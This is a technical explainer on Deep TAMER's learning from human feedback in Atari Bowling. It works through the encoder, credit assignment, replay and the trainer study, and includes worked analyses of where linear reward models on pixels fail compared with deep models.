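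The encoder is a convolutional network, a type of network that applies the same small filters all over an image. It has 76,035 parameters and turns the two screens into 100 numbers. Warnell and colleagues trained it before any person was involved, as one half of an autoencoder. In an autoencoder, the encoder f compresses a state s and a second network, the decoder g, tries to rebuild the state from the compressed version. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

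(1/M) Σ ‖s − g(f(s))‖²

The M training states came from a simulated player that chose actions at random. After training, the researchers discarded the decoder and froze the encoder, so human feedback never changed the encoder.

This procedure gives the encoder no information about which parts of the screen matter for bowling. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ball accounts for 20 of the 51,200 numbers. If the copy leaves out a bright ball, the squared error is 20. An error of 0.02 in every pixel gives about the same total. An autoencoder can produce a good copy of the lane and still omit the ball, although Deep TAMER's results suggest that this one kept enough information for the agent to play well.

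The reward head passes the 100 features through two layers of 16 units. Its four outputs are the predicted human rewards for the four actions. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, as in the original TAMER.

### How the agent learns from a key press

Deep TAMER takes 20 actions per second and assigns credit by the same rule as the Mountain Car agents, but with a much wider window. Warnell and colleagues treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely, though they also give the lower limit as 0.28 seconds. A window of 3.8 seconds covers 76 steps, so each step receives a credit of about 0.013.

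For a signal h and a recent step i with credit cᵢ, the loss is

cᵢ [Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ) − h]²

Each step in the window thus becomes a training example of its own, with the trainer's number as its label and its credit as its weight. The original TAMER instead has a single loss for the whole window:

[h − Σ cᵢĤ(sᵢ,aᵢ)]²

The original loss is zero whenever the credit-weighted average of the predictions matches the signal. Suppose two steps have a credit of 0.5 each, the trainer gives 1, and the model predicts 2 for one step and 0 for the other. The average is 1, so the original loss is zero and the model doesn't change. Under Deep TAMER's loss, both predictions are wrong by 1, so the total loss is 1 and training moves both towards the signal.

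When the credits add up to 1, the two losses have a simple relationship. If Ĥ̄ is the credit-weighted average of the predictions, then

Σ cᵢ(Ĥᵢ − h)² = (Ĥ̄ − h)² + Σ cᵢ(Ĥᵢ − Ĥ̄)²

Deep TAMER's loss is the original TAMER loss plus a penalty for predicting different rewards for steps in the same window. This pushes the model to predict similar rewards for all of those steps, even though the window may contain both a swerve the trainer liked and three seconds of unimportant key presses. The model has to learn the difference from other signals, whose windows contain other mixtures of steps. Either loss can be used with a deep or a linear model, and both give the same first correction to a linear model whose weights are all zero.

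Deep TAMER also reuses feedback. It stores every signal, together with the steps that received credit for it, in a feedback replay buffer. The agent updates its reward head as soon as a new signal arrives. Every 10 steps, it also makes a replay update, which draws several stored signals at random and averages their corrections. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 steps, so there were roughly five replay updates for every two signals.

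A 15-minute session at 20 steps per second has 18,000 steps, enough for 1,800 updates from the buffer. New signals add about 720 updates, for a total of about 2,520. Warnell and colleagues put the usual number of signals per session at around 1,000, which would raise the total to about 2,800. If each buffer update draws four signals, the agent makes 7,200 draws, so it draws each signal between seven and ten times on average.

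Replay is a drawback when the trainer's standards change. Old signals fade in the original TAMER, but Deep TAMER keeps all of them and samples them equally. If a trainer praises a three-pin throw early in the session and punishes the same throw ten minutes later, the agent continues to train on the early praise. Deep TAMER still got good results in Bowling within 15 minutes.

### Nine trainers and a quarter of an hour

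Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two games of Bowling to become familiar with it and to give the experimenters a score for comparison. They then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and could ask the experimenters questions. The experimenters then reset the agent and recorded a 15-minute session.

On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after about 7 minutes. By the end they had also passed a harder standard, a professional game tester's score of about 150. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their trainers, and the others roughly matched theirs. The trainers had played only two games, so the comparison shows that people could teach the game better than they could play it as beginners. The learning curves were noisy, which Warnell and colleagues attributed to the randomness of the training updates.

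The 15 minutes leave out the trainers' practice and the time it took to collect the random play and train the encoder.

Warnell and colleagues compared these agents with two that learned from the game's score. Double DQN is a deep version of Q-learning that corrects a tendency to overestimate rewards, and A3C trains a policy with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. Neither learned anything useful in 15 minutes, which is unsurprising because these methods normally need tens of millions of steps. But they did badly even with 50 to 100 million. Published agents that had trained for days scored between 35 and 70.

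The way Bowling awards points may be part of the reason. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) explains that the game adds the points for a strike only at the end of the next turn, together with the points for that turn, so an agent has trouble working out which throw earned them. A human trainer sees the pins fall and can press "good" immediately.

Warnell and colleagues also compared Deep TAMER with a 2017 method by Hester and colleagues that uses recorded human play to start a deep Q-learning agent, and that method failed too. In 2021 seminar slides on the study, Alex Tsolovikos attributed the failure to the difficulty of demonstrating the game. This would fit the trainers' own modest scores, and Bowling is the kind of task that is supposed to be easier to judge than to do.

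### What later agents scored

These were strong results for 2018, but the game is no longer hard for agents that learn from its score. Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER's average at around 180 and its best score at around 200. MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, averaged 260 in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). In that paper's results table, random play scores 23 and a human scores 161. Agent57 averaged 251 in *Agent57* (2020), and Go-Explore, which returns to promising earlier positions and explores from there, reached 260 in *First return, then explore* (2020).

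Deep TAMER's lasting advantage over these agents is how quickly it learned. They all learned from far more play than a human trainer could watch. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent called MEME reached 262 after 200 million video frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Agent57 scored only 34 in that comparison after a billion frames and needed 90 billion to reach 240. Newer methods don't always score well. In *MiniZero* (2023), four versions of MuZero scored between 54 and 57.

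Xiao and colleagues combined human feedback with the game's score. A human operator watched recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, and marked actions and states as good or bad. A deep network learned to predict these marks, and the agent received a small bonus on top of the game's score when it followed the network's confident predictions. The agent averaged 187, slightly above the figure they reported for Deep TAMER.

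### The linear agent and the explanation for its failure

Warnell and colleagues also had people train the original, linear TAMER on the same pixels for the same 15 minutes. Nine people trained each kind of agent in the final version of the study, but only five trained the linear one in an earlier version. The linear agent had a separate list of 51,200 weights for each action, one for each pixel value, and it never learned to play usefully.

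Each action needs its own list of pixel weights because the pixels describe only the state. If all four actions shared one list, changing the screen would raise or lower all four predictions equally, and the agent would prefer the same action in every situation.

Warnell and colleagues called the linear model the "likely" cause of TAMER's failure. Tsolovikos later wrote, without that qualification, that TAMER "Fails, since it uses a linear model". *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) presents Deep TAMER as a way to overcome the limitations of TAMER's linear modelling.

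In their own summary, Warnell and colleagues credited Deep TAMER's success to both the deep reward model and the new procedure for training it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) likewise describes the autoencoder and the replay buffer together as the answer to learning from sparse feedback. The linear model could still have caused the linear agent's failure, but that agent also lacked other things that these accounts credit.

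| | Linear TAMER | Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainable part receives | 51,200 pixel values | 100 features from the encoder |
| How it predicts reward | A weighted sum for each action | Two layers of 16 units, shared by all actions |
| What it learned before the session | Nothing | A compressed description of the screen, from random play |
| Weights to learn from feedback | About 204,800 | About 2,000 |
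| Loss | One error for the whole window | A separate error for each step |
| Use of each signal | Once | Repeatedly |
| Updates in 15 minutes | About 720 to 1,000 | About 2,520 to 2,800 |

The agents also received different feedback. A trainer can praise good throws and correct small errors once an agent begins to hit pins, but may have little to do except punish an agent that never improves. The linear agent's failure led to this difference in feedback, which could in turn have prolonged the failure. A fair test of the two models would train both on the same recorded signals.

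Warnell and colleagues also compared two delay densities, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward model from the other differences in the table.

### Counting what the feedback had to teach

The linear agent had 4 × 51,200 = 204,800 weights, or four more if each action also had a constant. Deep TAMER's reward head had

(100 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 4 + 4) = 1,956

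including the constants for each unit. So the more powerful model had about a hundredth as many numbers to learn from the trainer. The encoder's 76,035 parameters don't belong in this count because they came from pictures of the game, which the agent could collect without human help.

With about 1,000 signals, the linear agent had roughly 200 weights per signal and the deep agent had two. Bottou and Bousquet's bound on estimation error is therefore about 10 times larger for the linear agent. This comparison is rough, partly because a deep network's size is a poor measure of how easily it overfits.

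The linear model is also less flexible than the raw count suggests. Gradient descent starts from zero weights, and each correction adds a multiple of one feature list it has seen, so after 1,000 signals the weights are a combination of at most 1,000 lists. The agent in effect has at most 1,000 numbers to choose.

That is still enough for a linear model of raw pixels to fit the trainer's feedback perfectly in most cases. If none of the 1,000 credit-weighted lists is a weighted sum of the others, some setting of the weights reproduces all 1,000 signals exactly, including any that the trainer gave by mistake. The same weights may not work on the next throw, however. If they don't, more varied feedback might help, or it might show that no weights on raw pixels are good enough. A single 15-minute session is not enough to tell which.

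### Slow learning on a mostly unchanging screen

The linear agent may not have come close to fitting its signals. Most of the screen hardly changes during a throw, which can make learning from pixels extremely slow even when the right weights exist.

In an invented example, two screens have the same 5,000 bright background pixels, each with a value of 1. The ball covers 20 more pixels, also with a value of 1, but in a different place on each screen. The trainer wants the ball to swerve up on the first screen but not on the second, so she gives +1 for "up" on the first and −1 on the second. A linear model can match both signals exactly by giving positive weights to the ball's pixels on the first screen and negative weights to its pixels on the second.

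The agent now learns from the two screens in turn, starting with all weights at zero. Its step size is 1/5,020, so each update removes the whole error on the screen it has just seen. The trainer gives +1 on the first screen, and the agent's prediction there rises to 1. Its prediction on the second screen also rises, to 0.996, because the screens share 5,000 of their 5,020 bright pixels. The trainer then gives −1 on the second screen. The prediction there falls to −1, and the prediction on the first screen falls with it, to about −0.99.

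Each update corrects one prediction but makes the other wrong. The remaining error shrinks by 0.4 per cent each time (a factor of 5,000/5,020), so the agent needs about 170 updates to halve it. In a real session, a thousand signals are spread over four actions and many positions of the ball. The original TAMER uses each signal once, so it may finish the session having learned little more than which action the trainer praised most often.

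This is optimisation error. Subtracting the average screen from every state would remove most of the background and speed up learning considerably without changing the linear model. Replaying the signals would also help, because the agent could make thousands of further updates without new signals from the trainer.

The step size may also cause trouble. In this example, any step size above 2/5,020, or about 0.0004, makes the error on a repeated screen grow instead of shrink. Knox and Stone recommended 0.01 or less for Tetris, but here 0.01 would multiply the error by about −49 with each press. A suitable value is much smaller and depends on how the programmer scales the pixels. Finding it by trial and error is laborious because, as Tsolovikos pointed out, every new setting requires more time from human trainers.

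This shows that a linear model would probably have performed poorly under the original training procedure even if it could represent everything the trainer wanted, but it does not prove that slow learning caused the failure in Bowling.

### The missing comparisons

The most useful addition would be an agent with Deep TAMER's frozen encoder, loss and replay buffer, and a linear reward head. Its prediction for each action would be a weighted sum of the 100 features plus a constant, for 404 weights in all. It would differ from Deep TAMER only in lacking the head's two hidden layers.

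If this agent played well, the problem would have been the raw pixels, the training procedure, or both, rather than the linearity of the reward head. If it played badly while the deep head succeeded, the hidden layers would be necessary, at least with these features. That result would apply only to this encoder, since another might represent the same information in a form that a weighted sum could use.

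Training a linear model on the raw pixels with Deep TAMER's loss and replay buffer would test the effect of the training procedure. If this agent played well, it would refute the claim that a linear model is insufficient for pixels. Bad play would be harder to interpret, because replay cannot add information missing from a thousand signals. Training a deep agent that used each signal only once would show how much Deep TAMER's success depended on replay.

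Much of this could be done without new trainers by computing the best linear weights for the signals recorded in the Deep TAMER sessions. The best-fitting weights of smallest overall size are a weighted sum of the feature lists in the data, so with 1,000 signals there are 1,000 unknowns instead of 204,800. A researcher could fit the model to some of the trainers' sessions, test it on the others, and see whether adding sessions kept improving its predictions. The recordings would not show how well the agent would play, however, because a new agent reaches screens that the old one never produced.

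Later work does not seem to have filled the gap. Xiao and colleagues varied the type of feedback, the number of output branches and the confidence threshold in their own Bowling agent, but every version used a deep network. Their results do show that performance is sensitive to such choices. The agent averaged less than the human expert with one output branch, but did better than the expert with ten. The convolutional layers had the same design in both cases, so using a deep network was not enough on its own to beat the expert.

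*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) compares Deep TAMER with Deep COACH, a deep version of COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage. Deep COACH also has a pre-training phase without human feedback. The comparison helps in deciding how to interpret a trainer's signals, but it cannot test a linear model because both algorithms use deep networks.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) provides indirect evidence about a linear head. It measured how much information about a game a linear classifier could read from different encoders' features. Each classifier was trained on 35,000 frames and graded by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. On Bowling, always guessing the most common answer scored 0.33. Features from an untrained convolutional network scored 0.48, and those from a variational autoencoder,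 which is closely related to the kind of autoencoder Warnell and colleagues used, scored 0.50. Features from ST-DIM, an encoder trained by a different method without labels or human feedback, scored 0.96.

If Deep TAMER's encoder resembled the variational autoencoder, a linear head might well have failed on its features, while the two hidden layers could have recovered information that a linear head could not. A linear head would have been much more likely to succeed with ST-DIM's features. But the classifiers were trained to identify the state of the game on tens of thousands of labelled frames, whereas a reward head only has to rank four actions and learns from about a thousand human signals.

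Nine trainers per method is also a small sample for detecting differences smaller than the one in Bowling. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024), in *CREW*, note that most studies of people working with AI agents had fewer than ten participants, and often fewer than five. They used their own platform to run 50 participants in a week. The platform includes a modified version of Bowling in which an agent can receive either the image or a short list of the positions of the ball and pins and which pins are still standing. A researcher could therefore train a linear reward model on each input and see how much of its difficulty comes from the pixels.

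## Linear functions of pixels: worked examples and Atari comparisons

Warnell and colleagues suggested that a linear model was insufficient for Bowling's pixels. Some tasks really are beyond any linear function of pixels, but others that look just as hard are not. The difference comes from the formula. For each action a, the model predicts

Ĥ(s,a) = bₐ + wₐ₁x₁ + wₐ₂x₂ + … + w_ad x_d

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), wₐᵢ is its weight, bₐ is a constant, and d is the number of pixel values (51,200 in Bowling). Turning pixel i from black to white changes the prediction by wₐᵢ, whatever the rest of the screen shows. A white pixel may be a reason to raise the prediction when one pin is standing and to lower it when another is, but the model has to add the same amount in both cases.

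### A player and a target at the same height

In a hypothetical game, a player is on the left of the screen and a target is on the right, and each can be at the top or the bottom. The trainer gives a positive reward for firing when the two are at the same height and a negative reward otherwise.

Let p₁ be the total that the player's pixels add to the prediction for "fire" when the player is at the top, and p₂ the total when it is at the bottom. Let t₁ and t₂ be the same totals for the target, and let b cover the constant and the background. To get the sign right in every case, the model needs

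- both at the top: b + p₁ + t₁ > 0
- both at the bottom: b + p₂ + t₂ > 0
- player at the top, target at the bottom: b + p₁ + t₂ < 0
- player at the bottom, target at the top: b + p₂ + t₁ < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2b + p₁ + p₂ + t₁ + t₂ > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b + p₁ + p₂ + t₁ + t₂ < 0. These cannot both be true, so no weights work.

The proof assumes only that the player and the target never overlap and that each looks the same wherever the other is. It holds for any number of pixels, size of rewards and amount of feedback, so the model's error is approximation error. The model can get at most three of the four cases right. If the trainer gives rewards of +1 and −1 and the cases come up equally often, the weights with the smallest squared error predict 0 in every case.

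One extra feature solves the problem. Let p be 1 when the player is at the top and 0 when it is at the bottom, and let t be the same for the target. With their product as a third feature, the model can use

Ĥ = 1 − 2p − 2t + 4pt

which is 1 when the heights match and −1 when they differ. A neural network can learn such a feature for itself. A single hidden unit that computes max(0, p + t − 1) has the same value as pt in all four cases.

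A designer who can measure the two heights, y_p and y_t, needs only one feature, however many heights are possible. If the heights are whole numbers, ½ − (y_p − y_t)² is positive when they match and negative otherwise. With raw pixels, the designer doesn't know in advance which products of pixel values matter, and 51,200 pixel values form about 1.3 billion pairs. Each pair would need its own weight for each action.

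### When the agent only has to rank the actions

An agent can act well on wrong predictions if they rank the actions correctly. But if the only alternative to firing is waiting, a linear model can't rank them correctly either. The difference between two linear functions is itself linear, so the proof also shows that no such model ranks "fire" above "wait" exactly when the heights match.

The result changes if the agent can move. Suppose there are ten possible heights and the actions are "up", "down" and "fire". The agent should move towards the target's height and fire when it gets there. These predictions produce that behaviour:

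Ĥ(up) = y_t − y_p

Ĥ(down) = y_p − y_t

Ĥ(fire) = ½

When the heights match, the first two are 0 and "fire" has the highest value. Otherwise one of the first two is at least 1, so the agent moves in the right direction. All three are linear functions of the pixels, because the weights can add the target's height through its pixels and subtract the player's height through the player's pixels. The earlier contradiction disappears because the action that now scores higher than "fire" is different in each of the two mismatched cases.

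So a linear model of pixels can express the right policy even though it cannot match the trainer's rewards for firing. However, TAMER fits the rewards, and the best fit may not give that policy. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for the right action and −1 for the other two, and every combination of heights and actions comes up equally often. Writing D for y_t − y_p, the weights with the smallest squared error predict

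| | "Up" | "Down" | "Fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any D | (2D − 1)/10 | (−2D − 1)/10 | −0.8 |
| Target one step higher (D = 1) | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Same height (D = 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The agent follows the target and never fires. Firing is right in only 10 of the 100 combinations, and the model cannot single those out, so it gives "fire" the same low average everywhere. With two possible heights instead of ten, the same calculation would give a perfect policy. Live training might also do better than the table suggests, because the trainer would keep punishing the agent for moving away from a target it had reached. Adding a feature that equals 1 when the heights match fixes the problem for any number of heights.

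### When the target never moves

If the target stays in one place, the right action depends only on where the player is, and a linear model can store a separate value for each position. In the simplest case, the player is a single white pixel, and each pixel's weight is the prediction for that position, as in a table.

A larger player covers some of the same pixels in neighbouring positions, but a linear function can still match the trainer's rewards. For example, a player two pixels tall can be in three positions in a column of four pixels. The trainer wants it in the middle and gives rewards of −1, 1 and −1. The weights −1, 0, 1 and −2, from top to bottom, match all three rewards, since −1 + 0 = −1, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1.

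The toy car that had to stay in the middle of its lane posed the same problem, and a linear model failed when its only features were a constant and the car's position. For a single moving object, a linear model can do better with an image than with the object's exact coordinate, because the pixels act as many features instead of one.

This works whenever the screens are linearly independent, meaning that no screen is a weighted sum of the others. The four screens in the first game are not linearly independent. The two with matching heights add up, pixel by pixel, to the same picture as the two without, so the model's predictions for the two pairs must also have the same sum.

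### Which case Bowling resembles

Bowling has elements of both. Before the first throw of each turn, all ten pins stand in their usual places, so the best action depends mainly on the bowler's vertical position on the screen. Once the ball is rolling, the best moment to spin it depends on where the ball is. Both decisions resemble those in the game with a fixed target.

On the second throw, however, the best aim depends on which pins are left. A high release suits a high pin and a low release suits a low one, as in the game with a moving target. The agent can move up and down, so a linear model may still rank the actions correctly when a single pin remains. With several pins left, the best aim may not be a sum of separate contributions from each pin. The buttons also do different things before and after the release. If the bowler stays in view, pixels that raise the prediction for "up" before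 the release, so that the agent walks up, also raise it while the ball is rolling, and the ball's pixels then have to outweigh them.

A very good player would rarely need the second throw. Ten strikes score 270, the maximum in this version of the game. Each of the first eight turns earns 30 points, the ninth earns 20 and the tenth earns 10. An agent that always threw a strike would only face a full set of pins. The same-height proof therefore doesn't show that a linear model of pixels must play Bowling badly, though it suggests that such a model would struggle to recover from an imperfect throw.

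The Atari software makes the task easier still. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that the original version of this software, which most researchers use to run Atari games, had no randomness. Every game started in the same state, so an agent could get a high score by memorising a good sequence of actions. A greedy agent with fixed weights would play the same game every time, so it would only need to rank the actions correctly on the screens from that game. At 20 steps per second, a five-minute game has 6,000 screens. Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions", which make the software sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so that memorising a sequence no longer works.

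### How much feedback a linear model can fit

A linear model can match any n signals h₁, …, hₙ on n linearly independent screens x₁, …, xₙ. We can write the weights as a weighted sum of the screens, w = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Requiring w · xⱼ = hⱼ for every screen gives n equations in the n unknowns a₁, …, aₙ, which have a solution because the screens are independent.

In the earlier example, two screens shared 5,000 background pixels and had a 20-pixel ball in different places, and the trainer gave +1 on one and −1 on the other. The solution is a₁ = 1/20 and a₂ = −1/20. Each background pixel gets a weight of 0 because the contributions from the two screens cancel. Each ball pixel gets 0.05 on the first screen and −0.05 on the second.

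With 51,200 pixel values, a linear model can therefore match any rewards on up to 51,200 independent screens. If it only has to get the sign right, it can often manage more. Thomas Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*, counted the ways of labelling N inputs "good" or "bad" that a weighted sum of d features can reproduce:

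C(N, d) = 2 [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The formula holds when every set of d inputs is linearly independent. If N is no larger than d, the model can reproduce all 2ᴺ labellings. At N = 2d it can reproduce exactly half, so a model with 51,200 features could reproduce half of the possible labellings of 102,400 inputs.

In the game with two heights, the features are a constant, p and t, so d = 3, and there are N = 4 cases. The formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two missing ones are "good when the heights match" and its opposite.

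Real game screens are less varied than these counts assume, because the same few objects appear on all of them. If two objects can each be in 100 places, they produce 10,000 different screens, but at most 199 of those are linearly independent. This limit depends on how many positions the objects have, so adding pixels doesn't raise it. The ball in Bowling can be in many places on the lane, and each state contains two screens, so the inputs for 1,000 signals may well be independent. A researcher with the recordings could check this by computing the rank of the inputs, which is the number of independent ones.

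If they are independent, some weights fit all the feedback from the 15-minute session, and the failure must lie either in generalisation or in training. Poor generalisation would not be surprising, because when the ball moves by its own width, it covers a new set of pixels, and what the model learned about the old ones doesn't carry over. A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so it can recognise the ball in places where it has never seen it.

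A model can fit its training data perfectly and still make many errors on new data. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017), demonstrates this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each of the 50,000 training images, which avoids the full grid of bumps that would be impossible for images. The model matched every training label but was wrong on 46 per cent of new images, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. Passing the images through 32,000 random, untrained filters first gave better features, and a model still linear in its weights was then wrong on only 17 per cent. The experiment used category labels and far more examples than a human trainer could give, so it does not show how well a reward model would do.

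### Why gradient descent is slow on pixels

The other possibility is that good weights exist but the agent does not reach them in time. Each update on a single screen x multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α‖x‖², where α is the step size and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The error therefore shrinks only if α is below 2/‖x‖². If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, this limit is 65,025 times smaller.

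With many similar screens, a step size small enough to be safe can be far too small to be useful. Take 100 screens with the same 5,000 white background pixels, and a ball that covers 20 pixels in a different place on each. Suppose the agent averages the corrections from all 100 screens before it changes its weights. Each update then has two effects:

- It multiplies the error that all the screens have in common by 1 − 5,000.2α.
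- It multiplies the errors that differ between screens by 1 − 0.2α.

α must be below about 0.0004, or the common error will grow. Even at that limit, each update multiplies the errors that depend on the ball's position by 0.99992, so the agent needs about 8,700 updates to halve them. The linear agent in Bowling made at most about 1,000 updates, each using only one signal.

Subtracting the average screen from every input almost removes the difficulty. If we also add a constant feature, the two factors become 1 − α and 1 − 0.2α. A step size of 1 then removes the common error in one update and halves the other errors in about three updates.

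Researchers who used linear models on Atari games already did something similar. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) followed earlier work in removing the background from each screen to save computation. They estimated the background from 18,000 samples of random play. Warnell and colleagues mention no such step for their linear agent, which received the same greyscale screens as the deep one. They chose most of their system's settings by intuition because human feedback was too hard to collect for a proper search.

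Delayed feedback makes the problem worse. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. They think this is why a wide window of delays worked better than a gamma density that gave those actions little credit. But the original TAMER averages the screens in the window before it learns from them. The background looks the same in all 76 steps, so it keeps its full strength in the average, while a moving ball turns into a faint trail.

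Suppose the ball covers 20 new pixels at every step and the agent takes the same action throughout. Each pixel of the trail then has a value of 1/76. The sum of the squared values along the whole trail is 20/76, or about 0.26, compared with 5,000 for the background. With two averaged windows like this, the agent needs about 13,000 updates to halve its error, compared with about 170 in the earlier example with two screens. This example is also invented, but averaging would weaken the signal from any small, fast object.

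### Linear and deep agents that learned from Atari scores

The best-known comparisons between linear and deep models on Atari games used environmental reward. The agents learned from millions of frames to estimate the value of each action, meaning the future score it would lead to. The agent in the Bowling experiment had to learn a different function, the trainer's opinion of a throw, from far less data. The comparisons are still useful because the researchers controlled for things that the Bowling experiment did not.

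In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen. Like Deep TAMER, DQN has a replay buffer. It also has a target network, an older copy of its weights that supplies the estimates of future reward and makes learning more stable. To test the value of the deep network, Mnih and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer and kept both of these aids. They trained each agent for 10 million frames with three learning rates and reported the best average score. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, lists the results beside those of deep agents without some of the aids:

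| Game | Linear, both aids | Deep, neither aid | Deep, replay only | Deep, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 826 | 1,089 |

The fair comparison is between the first and last columns, because the training procedure is the same in both. The deep network scores between 3 and about 100 times as much as the linear model. This is much better evidence against linear models of raw pixels than the Bowling experiment, but it doesn't show that the linear model couldn't represent good values. Similar screens slow learning, and trying three learning rates may not have been enough to overcome that. The linear agent still learned enough to beat random play on all five games, scoring 656 points against 68 on Seaquest, for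 example.

Comparing the first two columns of the table can be misleading because the linear agent had replay and a target network, while the deep agent had neither. Brunskill remarks that using a deep network alone sometimes made performance worse, and someone could conclude from these scores that linear models are at least as good as deep ones. Adding replay alone raised the deep agent's score on Breakout from 3 to 241. In Bowling, the deep agent had the advantage, since Deep TAMER had replay and the linear agent did not.

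The choice of learning algorithm also matters when every agent is linear. Defazio and Graepel compared several algorithms in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014). Each learned a linear policy or value function, so none could represent more than another. According to Liang and colleagues, the comparison supports the view that Q-learning is much more likely than Sarsa to become unstable on Atari games.

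Liang and colleagues then asked how much of DQN's success came from general properties of its network that a designer could build into fixed features. They trained linear Sarsa agents and improved the features step by step.

They started with "Basic" features, which divide the screen into 224 tiles and record which of the 128 Atari colours appear in each one. The same-height proof applies to these features because each object adds a fixed amount. An earlier feature set, BASS, also included pairs such as "red in this tile and yellow in that one", which are products like the one that fixed the problem in the same-height game. Yet in Pong, where the paddle has to meet the ball, BASS agents scored −19.0 on average and Basic agents −19.2, barely better than random play at −20.7.

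Liang and colleagues changed the pairs to record only the relative position of two colours, such as "yellow three tiles below red", anywhere on the screen. Pong agents with these features scored 4.9 after the same 5,000 games, so they usually won. The new features beat Basic, BASS and two other earlier feature sets in 41 of 53 games. BASS could already express many of the same relationships, but the agent had to learn them separately for each part of the screen, so the improvement probably came more from better generalisation than from a greater ability to represent the right values.

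Next they added pairs that compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which let the agent detect movement. This improved the average score in 40 of 49 games. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs" and recorded the blobs' positions instead of those of individual pixels. The complete set, Blob-PROST, has about 115 million possible features, although most never occur in any given game.

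The linear agents with Blob-PROST features came close to DQN's performance. Liang and colleagues trained 24 agents per game for 200 million frames each, and the median agent beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games. The comparison favoured DQN because its published scores used the best weights from a single training run, while Liang and colleagues used the weights at the end of training. They concluded that their agents were competitive but probably slightly worse overall. Machado and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, also call the performance comparable in several games. DQN kept a large lead in others, scoring 401 to 47 in Breakout and 57,997 to 1,228 in Star Gunner. Liang and colleagues suggest that features based on pairs of objects are not enough when an agent has to take in the whole screen.

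They also found a sign that high scores can depend on always starting from the same state. With the distance features alone, agents averaged 240.5 in Enduro after 5,000 games with identical starts. In the later experiments, each game began with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing, and the average dropped to 34.9 despite much more training. With features that also recorded movement, the average rose to 207.7.

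In Bowling, the linear agents averaged 59.1 against DQN's 42.4, and 22 of the 24 beat it. The best reached 91.1. In the same table, random play scores about 23 and the professional game tester about 155. So a linear model with well-chosen image features did no worse than a deep network when both learned from the game's delayed score, although neither played well after the equivalent of 39 days of continuous play. With human feedback, Deep TAMER passed the tester's score in 15 minutes. This suggests that the kind of feedback mattered more in this game than whether the model was linear.

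Blob-PROST would also suit a linear model of human reward. It turns a plain background into a few blobs, which should reduce the overlap between screens that slows learning. Its distance features also let feedback about one throw affect similar throws elsewhere on the lane. Training a TAMER agent with these features would test whether Bowling needs a deep reward model or only better inputs than raw pixels.

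## Linear reward heads on learned features: from Atari to current reward models

Features such as Blob-PROST need a designer who knows what to look for on a screen. An encoder can learn features from data instead, and a linear model can then score them. The reward for a state s is

R(s) = w · f(s)

where f(s) is the encoder's list of features and w is the list of weights. The weighted sum is called a linear reward head. Deep TAMER also had a frozen encoder, but its head had two hidden layers. Researchers have tried linear heads on Atari games, and many current reward models for text and images end in one. These models mostly learn from comparisons collected before training, although some newer systems convert real-time human reward into comparisons.

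### Learning the weights from comparisons

Suppose a person watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. Let f(A) be the sum of the features over all the frames in clip A, so that w · f(A) is the clip's total reward. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the choice depends on the difference between the two totals:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (f(A) − f(B))))

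This logistic function gives 0.5 when the totals are equal and about 0.88 when A's total is higher by 2.

Let d be the features of the chosen clip minus those of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison is log(1 + e^(−w · d)), which is small when the model gave the person's choice a high probability P. Gradient descent on this loss gives the update

w ← w + α(1 − P)d

For example, suppose f(A) is (3, 1), f(B) is (1, 2), and the person chooses A. Then d is (2, −1). With both weights at zero, P is 0.5, and a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to (0.5, −0.25). A's total is now 1.25 higher than B's, so P rises to about 0.78. If the person makes the same choice again, P rises to about 0.86. The second correction is smaller because P was already closer to 1.

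Comparisons avoid one of the problems with numerical rewards. In the Tetris example with a single height feature, the weight that best fit the trainer's numbers had the wrong sign. If she had compared the two placements on each board instead, d would have been −1 both times, and every correction would have moved the weight in the right direction.

They don't help when the features cannot express the preference. Suppose the features are pixels and the trainer in the same-height game compares each matching screen with a different mismatched one. The two values of d add up to zero, so no weights can predict both choices correctly.

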